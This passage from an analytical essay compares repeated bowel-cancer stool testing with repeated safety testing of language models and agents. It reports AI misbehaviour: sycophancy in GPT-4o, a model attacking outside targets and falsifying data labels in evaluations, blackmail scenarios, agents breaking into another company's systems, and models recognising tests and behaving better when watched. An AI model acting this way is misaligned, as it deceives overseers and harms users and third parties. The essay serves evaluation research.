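Bowel cancer screening is a good check on this mathematics because a later examination, usually of the bowel itself, shows who had something to find. The faecal immunochemical test measures traces of blood in a stool sample and counts as positive above a chosen threshold, often 10 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool. *Repeat Faecal Immunochemical Testing for Colorectal Cancer Detection* (Gerrard, Garau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 68 studies in which people took more than one test, using samples from different bowel motions within a month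 of each other. Bowel growths change little in a month, so these studies come closer to pure repetition than the COVID-19 studies did.

Sixteen of the studies compared one test with two for "advanced neoplasia" at the 10-microgram threshold. This category covers cancers and advanced adenomas, which are benign growths with features such as large size or abnormal cells. The second test reduced the number of missed growths by a median of only 12.7%.

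A weak test recovers few misses even when its errors are independent, so we can infer correlation only by comparing that figure with the first test's sensitivity in the same study. If misses are independent, the second test should catch the same fraction of the missed growths as the first test caught of all growths. Any shortfall gives a rough value for ρ, since the fraction recovered is s(1 − ρ). The table shows this comparison for the six studies with more than 100 growths.

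| People tested | Growths | First test missed | Second test should recover, if independent | Second test recovered | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | 211 | 163 | 37 | 15 | 0.60 |
| No symptoms | 112 | 85 | 20 | 11 | 0.46 |
| Mixed | 124 | 65 | 31 | 8 | 0.74 |
| Mixed | 149 | 87 | 36 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Mixed | 626 | 350 | 154 | 98 | 0.36 |
| Symptoms | 185 | 48 | 36 | 14 | 0.61 |

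Across all 16 studies, the first test missed 1,101 growths. If misses had been independent within each study, the second test would have recovered about 435 of them, but it recovered 206. It recovered fewer than expected in 15 studies, and in the other one the first test had missed only one growth. The median ρ is about 0.6.

These values of ρ assume that the second test was as sensitive as the first. We can check the last row of the table because it comes from an Edinburgh study that reported every combination of results (Gerrard, Maeda and colleagues, 2023, *Double faecal immunochemical testing in patients with symptoms suspicious of colorectal cancer*). Both tests were positive for 113 growths, only one was positive for 38, and neither was positive for 34. The first test found 137 growths and the second found 127, and the correlation calculated from the full results is 0.50 rather than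 the table's 0.61. The values in the table are therefore rough, but the correlation is clearly well above zero.

Some of the correlation between misses comes from counting different kinds of growth together. In Edinburgh, the first test caught 93% of cancers but only 57% of advanced adenomas. Even if misses were independent within each kind, a growth that the first test missed would probably be an adenoma, so the second test would be more likely to miss it too. This mixing alone would produce a correlation of about 0.17, which is only part of the total. Among the adenomas alone, the second test caught 11 of the 42 that the first missed, whereas independence predicts about 24. A detector that recognises some kinds of unsafe output better than others would show the same mixing effect.

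The results for cancer look much better in most studies, but they rest on very few cases. Nine studies compared one and two tests for cancer at the 10-microgram threshold. In four of them, the first test found every cancer. In the other five, it missed 18 cancers in total, and the second test recovered 10 of them, where independence predicts about 15. The second test recovered at least half of the missed cancers in four of these five studies. In the fifth, the first test found 31 of 35 cancers, and the second missed the same four again. If misses were independent, the chance of the second test missing all four would be about 1 in 6,000.

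The review's pooled estimates could also overstate the gain from a second test. In patients with symptoms, two tests together caught 98% of cancers, while earlier analyses had put one test at 88% to 90%. This is close to what independence predicts, but the two figures come from different groups of patients, which can differ a lot. In Edinburgh, a single test caught 84% of cancers in an earlier group, whereas the first test alone caught 93% in the group that completed two. Comparing one test in the earlier group with two tests in the later one would count this nine-point difference as a gain from repetition.

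Fanshawe and colleagues had even fewer cancers in their Oxford data, where 1,309 patients took two tests and ten had cancer. The first test found nine of the ten, and the second missed the same one. The estimated correlation between misses was 0.67. When they allowed for cancers that the hospital records might have missed, the estimate fell to 0.56, with a 95% range from 0.07 to 0.93. Ten cases therefore give very little information about how strongly misses are correlated, and the correlation is harder to measure for rarer conditions.

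False alarms were also correlated, which is an advantage. Of the 1,299 Oxford patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time. The second test wrongly flagged another 48, compared with about 116 expected if false alarms were independent. Presumably some people without cancer bleed persistently for other reasons. Estimates that assume independence are therefore too high for both detections and false alarms.

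### Growths that seldom bleed and growths that never do

A growth that bleeds only now and then may test negative, but repeated tests should eventually find it. In Edinburgh, 17% of patients had one positive and one negative test, which Gerrard and colleagues attributed to intermittent bleeding. The proportion did not clearly depend on the number of days between the two samples. An older study, *Immunological detection of occult blood in bowel cancer patients* (1985), collected up to six samples from each patient, and with six samples, no cancer patient tested negative every time. However, repeating the test won't find a growth that doesn't bleed at all.

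Three of the studies in Gerrard and colleagues' review gave people a third test, which allows a small check of the beta and systematic-miss models. The studies included 261 advanced growths. The first test missed 146, the first two together missed 111, and all three missed 94, so the third test found 17 of those the first two had missed. When fitted to the first two tests in each study, the beta model predicts that the third will find 18 and the systematic-miss model predicts 11. If misses were independent, the third test would find about 50. The beta model fits best, which suggests that many of the growths bled rarely rather than never. The numbers are too small to rule out the systematic-miss model, and it may well be that some growths never bleed while others bleed at widely varying rates.

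Growths that never bleed matter more when people take the test many times. Van der Meulen, Lansdorp-Vogelaar and colleagues (2016), in *Nonbleeding adenomas*, combined screening data with a simulation and concluded that repeated tests systematically miss some adenomas. They estimated that, for people who take the test every two years, these misses shrink the reduction in bowel cancers from 40.9% to 35.6% and the reduction in bowel cancer deaths from 59.0% to 55.2%.

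*Cost-effectiveness analysis of colorectal cancer screening in Shanghai, China* (Wang, de Jonge and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar correction in a model that follows simulated people from one screening round to the next. Some develop adenomas, which may grow and turn into cancer. The model adjusts the test's accuracy for adenomas that do not bleed and for people without adenomas who always test positive, so it includes both systematic misses and systematic false alarms. For a well-validated stool test, it uses a sensitivity of 7% for medium-sized adenomas, 47% for large ones, 66% for early cancers and 90% for cancers close to diagnosis.

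*Harms, benefits and costs of fecal immunochemical testing* states the assumption behind the rise towards diagnosis in the same simulation, which is that cancers that bleed do so more and more over time. A growth that every test misses while it is an adenoma may therefore become detectable once it is a cancer. This is probably why systematic misses reduce the programme's gain by only about four or five percentage points, and why they affect the number of deaths less than the number of cancers.

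Data from actual screening rounds are harder to interpret because new cancers appear between rounds. In *Factors associated with interval colorectal cancer after negative FIT*, Breekveldt, Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues (2022) followed more than two million people in the Dutch programme, which tests every two years. They estimated the test's sensitivity by comparing the cancers that screening found with those diagnosed after a negative test and before the next invitation. Sensitivity was 84.4% in the first round and 73.5% in the second. We would expect a fall if the cancers left after the first round were the ones that are hard to detect.

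The apparent fall in sensitivity would also be expected if the first round cleared a backlog of cancers. Screening found 53 cancers per 10,000 participants in the first round and 27 in the second, while the rate of cancers after a negative test hardly changed (10.4 and 9.6 per 10,000 people who tested negative). A second method, which compares the cancers after a negative test with the number expected without screening, gave a sensitivity of 76.4% in the first round and 79.1% in the second. The fall is therefore weak evidence of repeated misses.

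The measured blood levels are more informative. Half of the cancers diagnosed after a negative first-round test were in people whose sample contained no measurable blood. After two negative rounds, the share was 65%, based on the second sample. Lowering the threshold would not have made those samples positive. Some of these cancers may have begun to grow or bleed only after the test, so they may not all have been systematic misses.

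## Does rerunning the same prompt expose unsafe answers that one run misses?

Prompts differ in how often they lead to unsafe answers. A prompt that does so once in a thousand runs will nearly always look safe to a tester who runs it once. Directly measuring how common such prompts are requires running each prompt many times.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, without any tricks for getting around refusals. They collected 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1 and, for comparison, a single answer at temperature 0. A judge model scored every answer. The table gives the share of requests with at least one answer scored as harmful.

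| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With Llama-3.1-8B, about five requests drew a harmful answer on a single try, and about 230 (74%) did so within 10,000 tries. The 74% is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful. If each of those 230 requests had drawn exactly one harmful answer, only about 1 in 13,500 answers would have been harmful.

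The comparison also changes both the temperature and the number of answers, since the single answer was generated at temperature 0 and the 10,000 at temperature 1. The temperature change probably explains little of the increase, because Larsen tested two of the same models on other requests and found that compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers.

More runs also changed the models' safety ranking. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied when judged on a single answer per request. With moderate numbers of runs, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but beyond about 1,000 runs per request it gave harmful answers to more. It seems that more requests draw harmful answers fairly often from Qwen, while more draw them very rarely from Llama. So Llama might be safer than Qwen for people who ask once, but less safe for someone who can retry thousands of times.

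### How many of the flags could be false alarms?

Each request gave the judge 10,000 chances to raise a false alarm, and one was enough to count against the model. Suppose every answer were in fact safe and the judge wrongly flagged each one with probability f, independently. The share of requests with at least one flag would then be

1 − (1 − f)^10,000.

One false alarm per 7,400 safe answers would be enough to produce Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, and one per 50,000 would produce Olmo-3-7B's 17.9%.

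An ordinary validation study is too small to rule out error rates this low. To be 95% sure the rate is below 1 in 7,400, a tester would need about 22,000 safe answers with no false alarms. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the requests and the judge, compared automated judges with the labels of five people. The labels covered four models' answers to 60 of the requests, using 17 methods of getting around refusals. One answer for each combination would give only about 4,000, and not all of them were safe.

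The differences between models suggest that most of Llama's flags are real. The same judge assessed all five models on the same requests. If its false-alarm rate were the same for every model, false alarms could explain the flags on at most 17.9% of Llama's requests, the share flagged for Olmo, so Llama would have given a harmful answer to at least 56% of the requests. But the rate may well differ, because a one-sentence refusal gives the judge less to misread than a response that adds background information and warnings.

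One pair of answers in Angell and colleagues' paper shows a real change in behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B refused to help with a fake passport in one run, but in another it warned that this is illegal and then began listing general steps. The judge gave the second answer 0.75 out of 1, the lowest score that counted as harmful.

The problem is worse when unsafe answers are rarer than false alarms. If a prompt's unsafe rate is 1 in 10,000, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, then 10,000 runs will produce about ten false flags and, on average, 0.7 true ones. A tester who counts any flag as a failure will almost certainly fail the prompt, usually because of a false alarm. But a person can read the roughly eleven flagged answers in a few minutes, so it makes sense to use the judge to select answers for review.

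*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how much incorrect flags can affect published results. Studies of attacks on language models usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs. When the paper multiplied the success rates by the share of flags that were correct, several rates dropped considerably. In one comparison, an attack that relies on many samples went from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction is rough, and it lowers the rate too much when one prompt has drawn several flags, because only one of them needs to be correct for the attack to have succeeded.

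### Three runs or a hundred

Broadwater compared ordinary benchmark practice with repeated inference by testing GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on the same 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. In the benchmark-style test, each model answered each prompt three times at temperature zero. In the repeated-inference test, it answered each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

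GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma looked about equally safe in the benchmark-style test, scoring 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. In the 100 runs at temperature zero, GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%. Broadwater attributes the contrast to the greater depth of testing, but depth can't fully explain it, because repetition makes an average more precise without pushing it up or down. Three runs and 100 runs of the same prompts should therefore give similar averages. Applying the benchmark's scoring rule to the labels from the 100 runs gives about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma. Chance is unlikely to explain differences that large, so the two tests probably differed in some other way.

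More runs increase the share of prompts with at least one failure, and this share was higher in the deeper test for all four models.

The failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was told to mark any answer to a harmful request as a failure unless it explicitly refused, even if the answer was harmless. It also counted gibberish as a failure. When only harmful answers were counted, the failure rates were 1.3% for GPT-OSS and 5.4% for Gemma. Most of GPT-OSS's other failures were gibberish, and most of Gemma's were answers that did not clearly refuse.

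Higher temperatures did not consistently raise the failure rate. In a preliminary test on Gemma with other prompts, it rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main study, it stayed roughly level for three models and fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS.

Broadwater's warning that runs may not be independent applies to only some figures. The study predicts about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. That expected number is correct even if failures cluster, provided the rate is right.

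The failure rates settled after 20 to 50 runs per prompt, and Broadwater suggests that testing can stop at that point. Stopping then is reasonable for estimating an average but not for finding rare failures. A prompt with an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of producing an unsafe answer within 50 runs.

Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, recommend even fewer answers per prompt. They generated between one and five answers per prompt with four small models and counted a prompt as harmful if any answer was. The share of harmful prompts rose with the number of answers, and most of the increase came by the third. But with three answers per prompt, they found only 16 successes for distilgpt2, an old model with little safety training, and four for Gemma, so one more or less would change Gemma's figure by a quarter. They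 labelled the answers using simple rules based on refusals and instruction-like text. In the 10,000-answer experiment, some requests drew their first harmful answer only after thousands of runs, so the small increase between three and five answers is weak evidence that three are enough.

### Two models with the same average

Consider two hypothetical models that each give unsafe answers in 1% of runs, averaged over all prompts, and a detector that makes no mistakes. In the "even" model, every prompt has a 1% chance of producing an unsafe answer on each run. In the "patchy" model, 1% of prompts always produce one and the rest never do. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer in 100 runs, with prompts picked at random from a large collection.

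| How the 100 runs are used | Even model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs of one prompt | 63% | 1% |
| One run of each of 100 prompts | 63% | 63% |

All four cases average one unsafe answer per 100 runs. If a tester runs a single prompt 100 times on the patchy model, there is a 1% chance that all 100 answers are unsafe and a 99% chance that none are. If every run uses a new prompt, each run has its own 1% chance of being unsafe with either model, so the two look identical. To tell them apart, the tester has to rerun a prompt that has already failed. The patchy model will fail again every time, while the even model has only a 1% chance of failing on each rerun.

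The same effect occurs to a lesser degree with any spread of unsafe rates. If p is a prompt's unsafe rate, the chance that n runs of a randomly chosen prompt are all safe is the average of (1 − p)^n over the prompts. This is larger than (1 − the average p)^n whenever prompts differ in p and n is more than 1. Runs of one prompt can therefore be independent given its unsafe rate and still be less likely to expose an unsafe answer than the average rate suggests.

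At temperature zero, real models are close to the patchy extreme, where each prompt fails either every time or never. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), the same four models answered a larger set of about 225 prompts three times each, and 14.4% of the answers were failures. If every combination of prompt and model had failed at that rate, 63% of the combinations would have had no failures, and if each had failed either always or never, 85.6% would have had none. The actual figure was 81.7%. One model failed in 31.9% of its answers, yet about two-thirds of its prompts had no failures, almost exactly what all-or-nothing failure would produce.

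At higher temperatures, answers to the same prompt are more likely to receive different labels. When Larsen compared five answers per request, the judge's label changed for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature zero, depending on the model, and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Across all 20 answers per request, which covered four temperatures, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. Some of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer, and some came from inconsistent judging.

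How much the answers vary between runs also depends on the topic. In Larsen's closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers received the same label, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the model's training gives clear guidance on self-harm, while it is less clear whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. A tester who reruns only self-harm requests could therefore conclude that rerunning prompts doesn't help.

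Even within a topic, a prompt's wording can greatly change its unsafe rate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ordinary ways each, then estimated each version's unsafe rate with a method that needs far fewer samples than brute force. One request drew harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B about twice in 10,000 runs in its original wording, but 45% of the time in the worst of its 25 rewordings. A typical rewording will change the rate less. Still, for this request, a few runs of the right rewording would have revealed as much as thousands of reruns of the original.

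### From exponential growth to a slower curve

For a single prompt with unsafe rate p, the chance that n runs produce no unsafe answer is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. In a collection of prompts with different unsafe rates, the share that have not yet produced an unsafe answer shrinks much more slowly. Suppose a quarter of the prompts have an unsafe rate of 10%, a quarter 1%, a quarter 0.1% and a quarter 0.01%. The table gives the share of prompts that have produced at least one unsafe answer, again assuming a perfect detector. The last column gives the share if every prompt had the average rate of about 2.8%.

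| Runs per prompt | Rate 10% | Rate 1% | Rate 0.1% | Rate 0.01% | All prompts | If all had the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% | 25% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 68% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | over 99.9% | 63% | 91% | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in runs raises the share of prompts found to produce unsafe answers by about 25 percentage points, because it mostly uncovers the quarter of prompts that fail next most often. The average failure rate is misleading here because it comes almost entirely from the prompts that fail most often, which a tester finds early.

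Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this slowing produces a power law. They set out to explain a puzzle in earlier data from repeated attempts to make several models comply with 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. But for most of the models, the average over all prompts followed a power law.

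The explanation lies in the prompts with rates close to zero. As with repeated detector misses, what remains undetected after n runs is mainly the cases with rates of about 1/n or less. Suppose that for small p the density of prompts with rate p is C × p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. The share of prompts that have revealed nothing after n runs is the integral of (1 − p)^n times this density. For large n, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and the integral comes to

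C × Γ(b) × n^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, under mild conditions: a power law with exponent b can arise only if the density of rates near zero has this form.

The exponent b determines how much additional testing helps. If b equals 1, as it does when rates are spread evenly from zero upwards, doubling the runs halves the share of undetected prompts. The beta model of detector misses is mathematically the same, with b = 0.3, which is why doubling the tests helped so little there.

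Llama 3 8B was an exception. It complied with every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no long tail of prompts with tiny rates, and the share of undetected prompts fell faster than any power law. Whether progress is slow therefore depends on the model and the set of prompts. Progress can also stop short of 100% if some prompts never produce an unsafe answer, as it does with systematic misses. The data came from attacks rather than plain reruns, so the exponents may not carry over to ordinary repeated testing, although the same mathematics applies.

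### Frontier models and agent tasks

In Broadwater's 90-prompt study, 50 chat answers to each of 225 prompts cost an estimated $0.95 per model, including the judge. At that price, the 3.13 million answers that Angell and colleagues collected from each model would cost about $260. Agent runs cost far more and have more opportunity to differ. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the generated text, and these small differences led to different strategies.

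Many agent tests still use one run per case. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks in which risk builds over several turns, ran each case once per model. It acknowledges that a single run can overstate or understate a model's vulnerability.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) repeated each case up to ten times. In each case, a simulated user tries to lead an agent into breaking a policy over a long conversation. The outcome depends mainly on what the agent did with its tools, so a cautious reply does not make up for a file the agent has already shared. The table shows the share of cases with at least one unsafe run for four of the 13 models. The last column gives the share expected after ten runs if every case had the same chance of an unsafe run.

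| Model | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 10 runs, if all cases were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 35% | 42% | 51% | 93% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 59% | 74% | 81% | 87% | over 99.9% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, ten runs exposed nearly four times as many vulnerable cases as one run, but fewer than half as many as expected if every case had the same unsafe rate. A beta distribution of unsafe rates predicts the results much better. Fitted to the figures for one and three runs, it predicts that ten runs would expose 10% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 47% for GPT-4o. The actual figures were 11% and 51%. Because the simulated user adapts to each reply, these repeats vary more than reruns of a fixed prompt. The share of cases exposed was still rising at ten runs, so more runs would presumably expose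 more.

The number of unsafe results can stay the same across runs even when individual cases change, because one case can become safe while another becomes unsafe. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 agent cases three times and found that the number of successful attacks barely changed. In 27 of 30 risk categories, each with two cases, the count varied by at most one. This supports using a single run to estimate the overall success rate, but it doesn't show that the same cases failed each time.

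*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, tested the newest models. It gave agents 110 ordinary office tasks in which a careless action could do harm, such as scheduling a meeting about an employee's performance without revealing the reason on a shared calendar. Each agent attempted each task five times. GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1%.

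For two of these models, Li and colleagues also report how many tasks had at least one safe attempt, which lets us bound how much the extra runs added. Gemini was unsafe in all five attempts on 59 tasks, in some attempts on 25 and in none on 26. Each of the 25 mixed tasks had between one and four unsafe attempts, so a single run of every task would have exposed unsafe behaviour on between 58% and 72% of tasks on average, compared with 76% for five runs. DeepSeek was unsafe in all attempts on 53 tasks and in some on 47, so a single run would have exposed between 57% and 82% on average, compared with 91% for five. For both models, one run would therefore have exposed most of the tasks that five runs did.

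These proportions probably don't apply to everyday office work. Li and colleagues kept only tasks on which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. This favours tasks with high unsafe rates, whereas repetition adds more when failures are rare.

False alarms may also explain part of the result for GPT-6 Astra, the safest model. The judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of 300 runs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. If it wrongly flagged 5% of safe runs, independently each time, about 23% of tasks with only safe runs would be flagged at least once in five attempts, compared with the 27.3% of tasks flagged for GPT-6 Astra. The real contribution of false alarms is probably smaller, because Li and colleagues improved the judge after this check and because false alarms that recur on the same tasks would affect fewer tasks.

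## Does unsafe AI behaviour have a window that every test can miss?

Unlike an infection, a model does not change between tests if its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed. A tester can make all 427 runs from the earlier example in one afternoon and gains nothing by waiting.

More runs can make up for random sampling, but the model's behaviour also depends on the situation. For example, it may misbehave only when a task turns out to be impossible, or only late in a long session. Reruns that never create that situation will miss the behaviour, no matter when they are done.

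A deployed service changes over time. The company that runs it may replace the model, rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation) or make a mistake on its servers. Such a change, if harmful, has a start and an end, so it has a detection window much like an infection's.

### How long the windows lasted

The shortest well-documented case involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. According to xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025 accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The company said it noticed the bad responses the next morning and disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

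The window for OpenAI's GPT-4o lasted several days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on 29 April that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day.

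Anthropic's Claude models had several overlapping server faults in the summer of 2025. The longest sent some requests to the wrong servers. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, dates it from 5 August to 4 September and thanks users for reports that helped to find the faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault corrupted the output of two larger models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, from 25 to 28 August.

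In 2026, users again complained before Anthropic's own tests found anything. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the company's programming tool. One reduced how much the model reasoned by default, another had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and the third limited the length of its replies. These changes, like the 2025 server faults, made Claude less competent rather than less safe, but an unsafe change could enter a service in the same way.

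The table applies the window formula from COVID-19 screening to these episodes. It assumes a perfect test with an instant result and counts days as the difference between the two dates.

| Episode | Window | Daily test falls inside | Weekly test falls inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, old instructions (July 2025) | 16 hours | 67% | 10% |
| Claude Opus, corrupted output (August 2025) | 3 days | 100% | 43% |
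| Claude Code, length limit (April 2026) | 4 days | 100% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, sycophancy (April 2025) | about 5 days | 100% | 71% |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning (March–April 2026) | 15 days | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, misrouted requests (August–September 2025) | 30 days | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Code, less reasoning (March–April 2026) | 34 days | 100% | 100% |

These figures overstate the benefit of scheduled tests, because a test helps only if it runs before the company finds the problem anyway. With GPT-4o, that left about three days, and a weekly test would have fallen within them 43% of the time. With Grok, it left at most 13 hours, so a daily test would have had little better than an even chance of running in time, and a weekly test about an 8% chance.

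Testing chat models more than once a day is affordable. At the prices in Broadwater's study, collecting about 470 answers every hour for a day costs $0.95 in total. Larger models cost more, but hourly testing would have allowed at least nine rounds of tests between the Grok update and the following morning.

Users have a great advantage over any scheduled test because there are so many of them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each of them asked one question, a behaviour that occurs once in a million answers would appear about 500 times a week, across far more situations than a test suite covers. The list of episodes is also biased, because it contains only problems that someone noticed and a company chose to describe. It probably omits brief faults and faults with rare triggers.

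### Tests inside the window that found nothing

A company usually knows when it changes its own service, whereas nobody knows in advance when a person will catch a virus. The company can therefore test every change before release instead of waiting for a scheduled date. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, and most of the results looked good.

None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a few users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and later called this the wrong decision. The update was already sycophantic before release, but repeating the same tests every hour would not have revealed this, because a test that doesn't measure a behaviour has zero sensitivity to it.

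The server faults of 2025 show a milder form of the problem. Anthropic said in its postmortem that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A test that scores only the final result can pass a run in which the fault occurred.

Most requests were also unaffected by the fault. If the fault occurred at random, ten test requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour would have had an 83% chance of including at least one affected request. If the fault affected 1% of requests, the chance would have been only 10%. The 100% in the table for this fault therefore means only that a test would have taken place while the fault existed.

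The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. An automated test normally opens a new session and works without a break, so it has no chance of triggering the bug, however many times it runs. Code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the tool all missed it, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

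The wording of a task can have almost as strong an effect as a condition of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. With a perfect detector, a 95% chance of detecting the behaviour at least once requires 24 runs at the first rate and about 750 at the second.

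Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found a similar effect with a much rarer behaviour. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, 100 runs, the number Apollo used for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, would have had a 16% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. But in 20,000 runs with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels, although the original rate would have produced about 34 cases. A tester who used only those prompts would have missed the behaviour.

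Test runs that share an environment can also all miss the same fault. Two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made the deleted-reasoning bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested versions meant for the public. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use exactly the version customers use.

A model's rate of unsafe behaviour can differ greatly between environments. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models would compromise infrastructure during the same hacking evaluation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. With a drop that large, a tester who used only the customer version would need over a hundred times as many runs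 to see the same behaviour as a tester working in the company's research environment.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Every run in which this happens can look safe, however good the detector is. Evaluators usually measure this recognition by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks like a test.

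Such remarks have become common. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported them in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Apollo's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra made them in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest level of reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level. At the highest level, Astra made them in 50.6% of samples. The two GPT models can be compared directly, but the Claude figure comes from a different test, so the figures don't measure a trend from Claude to GPT. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

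How much this harms repeated testing depends on whether recognition varies by run or by scenario. For the prompt with an unsafe rate of 1% and a detector with a sensitivity of 0.7, suppose the model always behaves safely when it recognises a test. If it recognises each run independently with probability 50.6%, the number of runs needed for 95% assurance roughly doubles, from 427 to 865. If it always recognises about half of the scenarios and never recognises the others, the recognised half will be systematic misses, however many runs are made. An overall recognition rate of 50.6% is compatible with either pattern.

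Anthropic suspected the second pattern in Claude Haiku 4.5. In one set of its tests, a model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that the set consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios and that the model had clearly recognised tests in all three. Anthropic inferred that the model probably knew throughout that it was being tested, even when it did not say so, and withheld the full results. Adding more variants of the same scenarios would not have made the results more trustworthy.

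Models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it, so the published rates can be too low. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that these models have significant awareness of evaluation and don't always verbalise it. For Claude Sonnet 5, released the same month, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely appear to distinguish tests from real use, and that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. Those effects matter more to a tester than how often the model mentions a test.

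OpenAI tried to make its tests harder to recognise by basing them on real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had previously given to AI agents, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them from the same point with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The gap suggests that the models could sometimes tell they were in a simulation, but other models had produced many of the original sessions and may mention such suspicions less often.

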